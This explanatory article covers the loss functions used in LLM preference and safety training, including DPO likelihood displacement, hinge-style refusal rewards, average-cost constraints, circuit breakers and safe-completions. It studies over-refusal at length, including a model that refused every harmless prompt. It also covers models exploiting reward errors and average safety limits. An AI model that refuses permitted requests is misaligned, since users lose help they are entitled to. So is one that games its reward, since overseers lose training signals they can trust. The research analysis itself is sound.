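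"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that training with DPO lowered the preferred token's probability by 0.21 to 0.96 in every setting tested. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Results were similar with IPO and in models that had skipped the earlier fine-tuning.

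A language model computes an internal vector h and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of h with that token's stored vector. A higher score means a higher probability. Training on a pair of tokens moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and h moves in a direction mostly unrelated to the preferred token's meaning.

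Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents negation and the second emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), which reduces emphasis and leaves negation unchanged. If h moves 4 units in that direction, the score of "No" stays the same, "Never" loses 4 and "Yes" gains 2. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.01 for "Never" and 0.14 for "Yes", they end at 0.45, 0.0001 and 0.55. "No" is now far more likely relative to "Never" than it was before, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

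For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

and the theory predicts more displacement when it is high. The derivation treats the internal vectors as freely adjustable, which they aren't in a real network, so the experimental test matters. The team trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs with low to high scores. The higher the score, the further the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups their probability rose. The number of edits separating two responses, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, did not predict displacement in these tests.

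### Training toward refusal that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from each model. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

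On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the drops were not a trade of safety for usefulness.

Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the pair consisted of two refusals. DPO learned to separate one refusal from the other, and probability moved from both toward compliance, even though the data contained no pairs with compliance ranked above refusal. Choosing the winner at random in same-type pairs gave similar results, so errors in the reward model did not cause the shift. The goal was a model that refuses, but the surrogate measured only how the responses in each pair compared. A 0–1 loss on the same pairs would have had the same problem, because it also ignores the pair's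 combined probability.

Later work treats displacement as unsolved. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the preferred response's probability relative to the reference model rose briefly under DPO and then declined. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical weakness of methods that train the policy directly on pairs. The evidence for a large loss of safety is narrower, since it comes from two small models and data in which most pairs were near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues found no displacement in a more varied set of human-rated responses.

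### When a lower probability is harmless

The probability of one exact text matters little in itself. A log-probability of −247 is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁷, so the model will never produce that text word for word, before or after training. Lowering it harms users only if the probability moves to worse responses, rather than to ones that say the same thing in other words.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be correct. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities were 0.10 for the preferred response, 0.05 for the rejected one and 0.85 for all the others combined, and β was 1. If the preferred response has a reward of 1, the rejected one 0 and the others 2 each, the best policy lowers the preferred response's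 probability to 0.041, almost the same as in policy A, because the other responses are better still. If the others each had a reward of −2 instead, the best policy would raise it to 0.62. The comparison data are identical in the two cases, so any loss computed from that pair alone would train the model the same way in both.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in general use. Refusal training is riskier because the alternative to a refusal is often the behavior training was meant to prevent. A developer can't tell from the training loss whether the model still refuses, but can check by sampling responses and counting refusals.

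### A better ratio with the wrong response still ahead

DPO's margin measures change from the reference model. A policy can increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's and still assign the rejected response a higher probability. The accuracy guarantee of Wills and colleagues covers only the change in that ratio.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the openly available DPO and RLHF models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. They also trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In the run they examine in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest.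 Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

If the reference model makes the rejected response exp(c) times as likely as the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). For two 100-token responses, c is about 10 if the preferred response's tokens are about 10% less likely on average. When β is 0.1 and c is 10, the loss on the pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the policy ranks it correctly. When c is 50, the loss must fall to 0.007.

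Some of these wrong rankings are optimal under the RLHF objective. With a 70% majority and β at 0.1, the best policy changes the ratio by a factor of about 4,800, which is too little to correct a pair that starts at 22,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong response. Length also lowers ranking accuracy, because longer texts have lower probabilities and preferred responses tend to be longer. But neither effect explains the whole gap between ideal and actual accuracy. On one dataset, perfect optimization would have ranked over 90% of pairs correctly for typical values of β, while the actual models reached 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length. The ideal figure may be somewhat too high, because its calculation assumes that a preference is nearly certain whenever all the available raters agree.

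Chen and colleagues don't recommend this ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and one of their experiments shows why. They tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training and had GPT-4 compare its responses with a baseline's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving during that decline, so a developer watching only the loss would have kept training after the win rate peaked.

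### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct way to prevent displacement is to reward the preferred response's own probability by adding −λ·log π(y⁺) to the loss. Whether this works depends on λ. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.92 for the reference model, 0.37 for policy A and 0.14 for policy B. Policy B now has a lower loss than policy A, but policy A's loss is still far below the reference model's. Policy A scores worse than the reference model only when λ is above 0.70.

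SLiC-HF has included a term that raises the probability of a target text from the start. The gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that when the target is the preferred response, this term keeps raising its probability after the hinge loss has gone flat. The drawback is that the model imitates a response that may only have been the better of two poor ones. Imitation alone is also less effective than training on comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a summarization model on preferred summaries only, its summaries beat human-written references 52% of the time, as judged by a separate ranking model, compared with 83% for SLiC-HF on the same feedback. The combined loss can work well. In a test with human raters, a version of SLiC-HF trained on the model's own ranked samples won 73% of four-way comparisons.

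In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger rise by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the method requires discarding at least 85% of the data.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which uses the difficult pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the easier ones for the preference loss. It outperformed DPO with an added likelihood term in training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses. ACPO instead mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response, while keeping that of the preferred one roughly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the convex penalty from which DPO is derived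 with a nonconvex one.

### Adding a margin

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score difference before applying the logistic loss. Its scores are the policy's own log-probabilities divided by response length, with no reference model. With γ = 0.7, the slope at a score difference of 2 is −0.21 instead of −0.12, so correctly ranked pairs have more influence on training. SimPO doesn't address displacement, because the loss still depends only on a difference.

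A fixed margin also requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. *AMaPO* (2025) describes several methods that vary the margin by pair, including one that sets it from the difference in an external model's rewards. In SA-DPO, Mohri and Zhong set it from meaning:

−log σ(m − τ·Δ),

where Δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses, which are vectors that represent their meaning. They chose τ ≈ 3.4 so that the average margin would match SimPO's 0.7. Two close paraphrases with Δ = 0.02 then need an extra 0.07, and two very different responses with Δ = 0.5 need 1.7. The method therefore depends on the embedding model, and a one-word change that makes an answer dangerous may hardly change Δ.

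Mohri and Zhong say that SA-DPO relaxes the requirement for near-synonyms. It does so compared with SimPO, but plain DPO adds no margin, so SA-DPO is at least as strict as DPO on every pair. It is therefore puzzling that, on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Any policy with an SA-DPO loss of 0.003 has a DPO loss at least as low, so a higher minimum can't explain why DPO stalled. The optimizer probably behaved differently on the two losses, perhaps because the added margin kept the slope steeper.

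On real data, SA-DPO's gains were modest for most pairs. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it ranked 79.0% of clearly different pairs correctly, against 78.0% for SimPO and 76.6% for DPO. The gains were larger on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, where SA-DPO ranked 70.0% correctly, against 65.0% for SimPO and 59.0% for DPO.

The 58.5% win rate for generated text comes from a different run, in which Mohri and Zhong trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 7,000 pairs. An automatic judge, PairRM, compared its answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 200 held-out prompts. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%. Because the comparison was with plain DPO, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scaling margins by meaning and how much from having a margin at all.

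## What do hinge-style refusal losses teach a model?

The hinge loss is zero once a margin is wide enough. Developers use the same shape in safety training, where a loss or penalty drops to zero once a refusal scores far enough above a harmful answer, or once a harmfulness score falls below a limit. A model trained this way learns to stay on one side of a threshold, but the threshold doesn't measure how much worse a dangerous answer is than a clumsy one. When a model over-refuses, declining requests it should have answered, the evidence points more to training data with too few harmless requests, and to developers equating refusal with safety, than to these losses, which are often blamed.

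### A reward fitted with the hinge loss

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI taught a chat model when and how to refuse. They wrote rules for the ideal response to each kind of request. For a request for criminal advice, for example, the model should apologize briefly and decline, without lecturing the user. A second language model, the grader, then estimates how likely it is that a response has each of about twenty features, such as containing an apology or judgmental language. These estimates, φ₁ to φ_N, enter the reward with adjustable weights:

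R_tot = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality to each prompt, ranked them by the rules, and minimized the average over all ranked pairs of

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse response) − R_tot(better response)).

This is the hinge loss with the gap in reward as the margin. The reward is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in them, and any local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks lack this guarantee. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

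Suppose the fitted reward gives an ideal refusal 2, a badly worded refusal 1 and disallowed content 0. Every better response scores at least 1 more than every worse one, so the hinge loss is zero. It would also be zero if disallowed content scored −100. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether disallowed content scores slightly below a badly worded refusal or far below it. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which favors small weights and so tends to keep the gaps near the required minimum.

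The size of the gaps between scores matters in the next stage, when reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. Suppose a model always refuses harmful requests, but in a preachy tone, and a change to its weights would make it give an ideal refusal 60% of the time and disallowed content 40% of the time. If an ideal refusal scores 2, a preachy one 1 and disallowed content 0, the change raises the average reward from 1 to 1.2. If disallowed content scores −100 instead, the change lowers the average to −38.8. A model that could refuse perfectly every time would do so under either scoring, so the size of the gaps matters only while the model still makes mistakes.

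The hinge is only part of the cause. Both sets of scores would also satisfy the 0–1 loss, because the rules rank responses without specifying how much worse one is than another. Mu and colleagues tested gaps set by hand. They gave the five classes of response evenly spaced values from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, with two middle classes tied, and in another run multiplied all the values by ten. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, but they could also make the model safer. The tenfold version was about as safe as a model trained on human safety data and refused far fewer harmless requests. The size of the safety reward relative to the helpfulness reward therefore affects behavior, even when the order of the classes stays the same.

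For the main comparison, members of the research team judged responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The prompts included 283 that the models should have answered and 70 that they should have refused.

| Safety training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

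Rule Based Rewards removed most of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. The loss of safety is probably larger than the table shows, because the "not unsafe" column seems to include responses to harmless prompts (no whole number out of 70 gives the unrounded figure, 97.27%). On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a separate safety classifier judged 95.2% of responses safe with Rule Based Rewards, 98.8% with human data, and 85.7% without safety training.

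These results are weak evidence about the effect of the hinge loss, since the two safety-trained models also differed in their data and in who judged the responses. The grader clearly mattered, because when Mu and colleagues used smaller graders, which judged the features less accurately, the trained models refused more harmless requests.

### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in the table was a second attempt. The first refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and, as a result, got what Mu and colleagues call a "perfect" safety score. They traced the problem to the comparison data. Annotators had supplied several responses to each prompt, but only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal ranked as bad. Examples of good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high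 as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

The team replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal, drawn from a list of about 50, and trained again. The new model refused 15% of harmless prompts instead of all of them. Since only the data had changed, this is good evidence that the data caused the collapse. A different loss would not have prevented it, because comparisons that contain no refusals can't show that refusing a harmless prompt is worse than answering it.

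Rule Based Rewards avoid this gap because the grader scores whatever the model writes during training, even refusals that no annotator thought to include. Adding these rewards to the overcautious human-data reward model reduced over-refusal by 16%.

### An average that hides unsafe answers

Another approach sets a limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. A positive cost means that a response is unsafe, and a negative cost means that it is safe. Their stated goal is to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average instead and call the result a "surrogate objective":

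average cost + d ≤ 0,

where the number d sets how strict the limit is. During training, a penalty on the average cost grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't.

The target is a step function, because a response is either unsafe or it isn't. The average constraint replaces the step with a straight line that continues below zero, so a very safe response can offset an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5, where a positive cost means unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though half of its answers are unsafe.

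Trained models show the same pattern. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) used DPO to train models under an average cost limit of zero, where a positive cost means an unsafe response. The version they considered best had an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of its responses were unsafe. A more cautious version had an average of −9.47 and a spread of ±12.41, which implies about 22%. They chose the first because it was more helpful and still met the limit. Any procedure that maximizes helpfulness under an average constraint will tend to choose such a model, because reducing the average cost further than the limit requires would make the model less helpful.

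The constraint also encourages excessive caution because it limits only the average cost. Lowering the cost of an already safe answer from −2 to −10, perhaps by replacing it with a bland refusal, allows more harmful answers elsewhere. A model can therefore be too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others while its average cost stays exactly at the limit.

### A penalty on each response

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each response's cost c with max(0, c) before averaging, so negative costs no longer offset positive ones. This function is a hinge with its kink at zero.

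| Cost of the response | Unsafe? | Counts toward the average constraint | Counts toward RePO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | no | −10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | yes | 5 | 5 |

For the model with costs of −10 and +5, the average penalty is now 2.5, so training continues to discourage the unsafe answer. Safe responses incur no penalty, so making them even safer does not lower the average.

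When the average penalty is exactly zero, no response is unsafe and the surrogate agrees with the target, but the two can differ widely when the average is even slightly above zero. An average penalty of 0.01 could mean that one response in 500 has a cost of 5, or that every response has a cost of 0.01 and is therefore unsafe by the cost model's standard. RePO multiplies the penalty by a weight λ, so if λ is below 100, the objective favors a response with a cost of 0.01 over a safe alternative that earns 1 less unit of reward. The weight rises while any violation remains, but only in proportion to the average violation, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control.

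A standard hinge loss, max(0, 1 + c), would penalize slight violations more heavily. A response with a cost of 0.01 would incur a penalty of 1.01. But a safe response with a cost of −0.5 would be penalized too, by 0.5, and the safe responses closest to the limit are probably those on sensitive but legitimate topics. Widening the margin would therefore reduce slight violations but also discourage answers that users should get.

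The practical algorithm departs from the formula. It first sorts responses into safe and unsafe, then adjusts the likelihood of each unsafe response according to whether it is more or less harmful than the model predicted at that point. An unsafe response that is less harmful than predicted can therefore become more likely. This moves a very harmful model in the right direction, but it doesn't penalize every violation.

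RePO nevertheless did better than Safe RLHF in Peng and colleagues' tests. The cost model judged the share of safe responses.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

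With Safe RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B's average cost was far below the limit even though 23% of its responses were unsafe. The comparison on this model is more informative than the one on Alpaca-7B, where the Safe RLHF results come from a model that Dai and colleagues had already released and whose training differed in other ways. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so it may overstate the safety of both methods. GPT-4, which had no part in the training, judged fewer responses safe but ranked the methods in the same order, rating 68.6% of responses safe for RePO and 45.9% for Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate. The rise in helpfulness scores suggests that RePO did not achieve safety by refusing everything, but an average over many prompts could hide refusals of particular kinds of harmless request.

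Other researchers have replaced the average constraint in different ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two in its survey of related work. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Rectifying the average instead

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the hinge after averaging. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

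average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d),

where d is the limit and λ is fixed. The order of the two operations matters. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, averaging first gives −2.5 and a penalty of zero, so the unsafe answer goes unpunished, as it does under Safe RLHF. Whenever the average is within the limit, the cost term has no effect on training at all.

Compensation is more limited in CS-RLHF than this example suggests. Its cost model outputs a number between 0 and 1, so no response can offset harmful ones with a large negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.05, then at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more. With a looser limit of 0.5, a response at 0.05 and another at 0.95 would meet the limit on average.

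Pandit and colleagues deliberately limit the average, arguing that enforcing safety on every sample would require a constraint on the worst possible response, which would make training brittle. That is a reasonable objection to a rule that no response may exceed the limit. It has less force against RePO, which averages the individual penalties and doesn't have to search for the worst response. Their introduction also describes guarantees for each response as essential against users who try to trick a model into unsafe answers, and a limit on the average does not provide them.

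Pandit and colleagues do prove a guarantee for large enough λ. If rewards are between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under the penalty exceeds the cost limit by at most ε on average and is at least as helpful as the best model that obeys the limit. This is because exceeding the limit by more than ε would bring a penalty larger than R_max, which is more than any response's reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain doubles, and so does the required λ. In practice, they use a moderate fixed λ and don't calculate R_max.

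Pandit and colleagues also criticize how Safe RLHF trains its cost model, which uses logistic losses on both pairs of responses and safe/unsafe labels. Five responses yield ten pairs but only five labels, and they argue that the pairs can outweigh the labels, giving a safe response a positive cost because the others are safer. If the annotators are consistent and the scores can take any value, fully minimizing the loss avoids this error. For example, scores of −10, −20, −30, −40 and −50 for five safe responses satisfy every comparison and label, with almost zero loss. The error can still arise when training stops early or the network can't produce such scores.

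Pandit and colleagues' examples of actual errors are more convincing. Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe rating to a reply that advised someone to call a locksmith and to a refusal that described the requested activity as dangerous and unethical. They attribute both errors to keyword sensitivity. Because the errors come from the cost model, a policy trained against it would learn to avoid those keywords however the penalty is rectified. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, but the method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so the result can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

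### A hinge on internal activity

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, apply a hinge to a model's internal vectors instead of its responses. They run harmful text through the original model and through a copy in training, and compare the vectors that the two produce. The loss is

max(0, cos(v_original, v_new)).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The first loss pushes the copy's vectors away from the original direction until they are perpendicular, and has no effect beyond that point. A second loss penalizes any distance between the old and new vectors on ordinary text and on refusals the model should keep. During training, the weight on the first loss falls by half, while the weight on the second rises from zero to the same level.

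This loss has the hinge's flat region but is not convex. If the original vector is (1, 0), the new vectors (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have losses of 0, 0.71 and 0.89. If the function were convex, the loss at the midpoint, (1, 1), would be at most 0.45, the average of the other two losses.

The loss also doesn't specify what the model should do instead of answering. Vectors inside a language model have thousands of dimensions, so thousands of independent directions are perpendicular to the original one, and all of them give a loss of zero. The model might refuse or produce nonsense. Zou and colleagues accept either outcome because their aim is to prevent the harmful text.

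The method reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 57.8% to 4.9% for Mistral-7B and from 12.4% to 1.2% for Llama-3-8B. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama, even though the text meant to preserve normal behavior included XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

A model can comply with fewer harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, so methods should be compared at similar rates of over-refusal. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful internal activity and stop the response, and set the thresholds so that the classifiers blocked about as many harmless prompts as circuit breakers did. With the better classifier, compliance with harmful requests was 12.5% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama, both higher than with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers therefore improved the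 separation between harmful and harmless requests, rather than only making the model refuse more often. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss stopping once representations are perpendicular, because the classifiers work in an entirely different way.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

In a typical over-refusal described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a model declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a routine computing task. XSTest and the larger OR-Bench are benchmarks of similar harmless prompts. Since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by the usual measures, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together.

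One cause of models refusing harmless requests is that harmful requests consist largely of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a request for help with a fraudulent video also contains "Can you help me" and a request to make a video. A model trained to refuse it may associate any of those phrases with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that almost never refused, using only harmful requests. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests before this training and all of them afterward. After training, it also refused 96% of loose paraphrases that shared few details with the originals.

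Nothing in that training set penalized refusing a harmless request, so a model that refused everything would have had the lowest possible loss. The team therefore added harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared two sets of these requests, keeping the harmful data the same.

| Harmless training data | Math problems refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused |
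|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 requests resembling the harmful ones | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

When fine-tuned with the general instructions, the model refused nearly all of a set of grade-school math problems. When fine-tuned instead with a much smaller set of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, it refused almost none of them. The type of fine-tuning was the same, so the difference came from the data. However, the model still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and it refused fewer harmful requests than before. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", which may miscount replies that decline in other words.

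Correct labels on look-alike prompts don't always solve the problem either. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why with a calculation about a single training step. For a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, let

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer).

Let g be the average gradient from the harmful examples in training. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients that would result from training on the look-alike prompt with a refusal or with a helpful answer. A small step of size η on the harmful examples changes m by about

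η · (g_refuse · g − g_help · g).

Learning to refuse the harmful examples raises m if it is more like learning to refuse the look-alike than learning to answer it. Suppose the two dot products are 0.6 and 0.1 and η is 0.01. Each step adds 0.005 to m, so a thousand steps would add 5 and multiply the odds of refusal over the helpful answer by about 150, if nothing offset the increase.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen, Hao and colleagues found that gradients from different harmful examples were very similar, so their effects accumulate. Gradients from look-alike prompts were more scattered. The calculation covers only the effect of harmful examples, which correctly labeled look-alikes counteract. It therefore shows why the optimizer may reach the right answer slowly or not at all, but not that the loss has its minimum in the wrong place. The team's method removes the components of the look-alikes'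 gradients that lie along the main directions of the harmful ones. It improved over-refusal by up to 14% relative to the next best method, and safety was slightly better.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell malicious from ordinary requests using the internal vectors of three models. The classifiers did this well, but they labeled OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but look malicious, as malicious. Chen, Hao and colleagues report that in Llama-2 the malicious prompts and their look-alikes are visibly separate in a middle layer and overlap more in later ones. The model seems to have the information needed to distinguish them at some point, even if its final decision uses that information poorly. Where the two kinds of prompt overlap, any training that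 pushes harder on malicious prompts will also push on their look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues report that one existing defense cut successful attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5.5% but refused 76% of the harmless prompts.

The form of the refusal may also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the responses used in safety training into the statement of refusal and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement itself is a significant cause. A model can learn to produce a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" from superficial cues because the phrase fits any prompt, whereas an explanation has to refer to what is wrong with the particular request.

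### When refusing stands in for being safe

Using refusal as a surrogate for safety leads to over-refusal, and a model that has learned to refuse certain requests may also answer others that are just as harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example with two differently worded requests for the same hazardous technical information. OpenAI's o3, which had learned a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, answered the neutral version in full and declined the one that sounded more suspicious. Its training had focused on the apparent intent of the request, although the danger came from the content of the answer.

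The language of a request has a similar effect. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Their internal vectors still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. So the models had learned to refuse in some settings without learning to act consistently on that distinction.

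A correct refusal may still be less useful than it could be. A person who asks about a dangerous procedure might benefit from an explanation of the risks or a safer way to reach the same goal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTSTEER* that methods that adjust a model's internal activity to make it refuse often produce short, fixed phrases with no explanation. These phrases get the best possible score under a loss that depends only on whether the model refused.

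### Rewarding help within safety limits

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the choice between answering and refusing with a reward for the response itself. In the safe-completion method that Yuan and colleagues describe, one model scores a response's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

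A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering good alternatives. A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, so it gets little reward. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe as the other model on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety advice 2.

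Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The reviewers also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses as clearly unsafe. This is good evidence that the new training reduced unhelpful refusals without making the model less safe overall. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward formula, because the safe-completion model had also learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning.

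Multiplying the two scores allows enough helpfulness to outweigh a mild safety violation, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". Suppose a fully helpful answer is a borderline violation, with h = 1 and s = 0.75, and a more cautious answer is fully safe, with h = 0.7 and s = 1. The borderline answer earns 0.75 and the cautious one 0.7, so training favors the violation.

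A severe violation earns 0, the minimum, which is also what a safe but useless reply earns. Suppose the best refusal a model can write has a helpfulness of 0.1, and a full answer with a helpfulness of 1 has a 20% chance of being perfectly safe and an 80% chance of being a severe violation. The full answer earns 0.2 on average and the refusal earns 0.1, so the objective favors the full answer. If the model can instead write a refusal with a helpfulness of 0.7, the full answer has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being safe exceeds 70%. Rewarding constructive refusals therefore also discourages the model from risking severe violations.

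In the tests, safe-completion models did not become more reckless in this way. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade the severity of unsafe responses. After safe-completion training, a smaller share of them were severe, both in the controlled comparison and in the released models. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the method itself made failures less severe.

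## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward?

A KL penalty slows a model's drift toward responses whose reward is too high, and this has often kept training from ruining a model. But the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it penalizes an improvement as much as an exploit that moves the model equally far. It protects least against rare, very large errors in the reward. Some widely used training code also applies a different penalty from the one in the formula.

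### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

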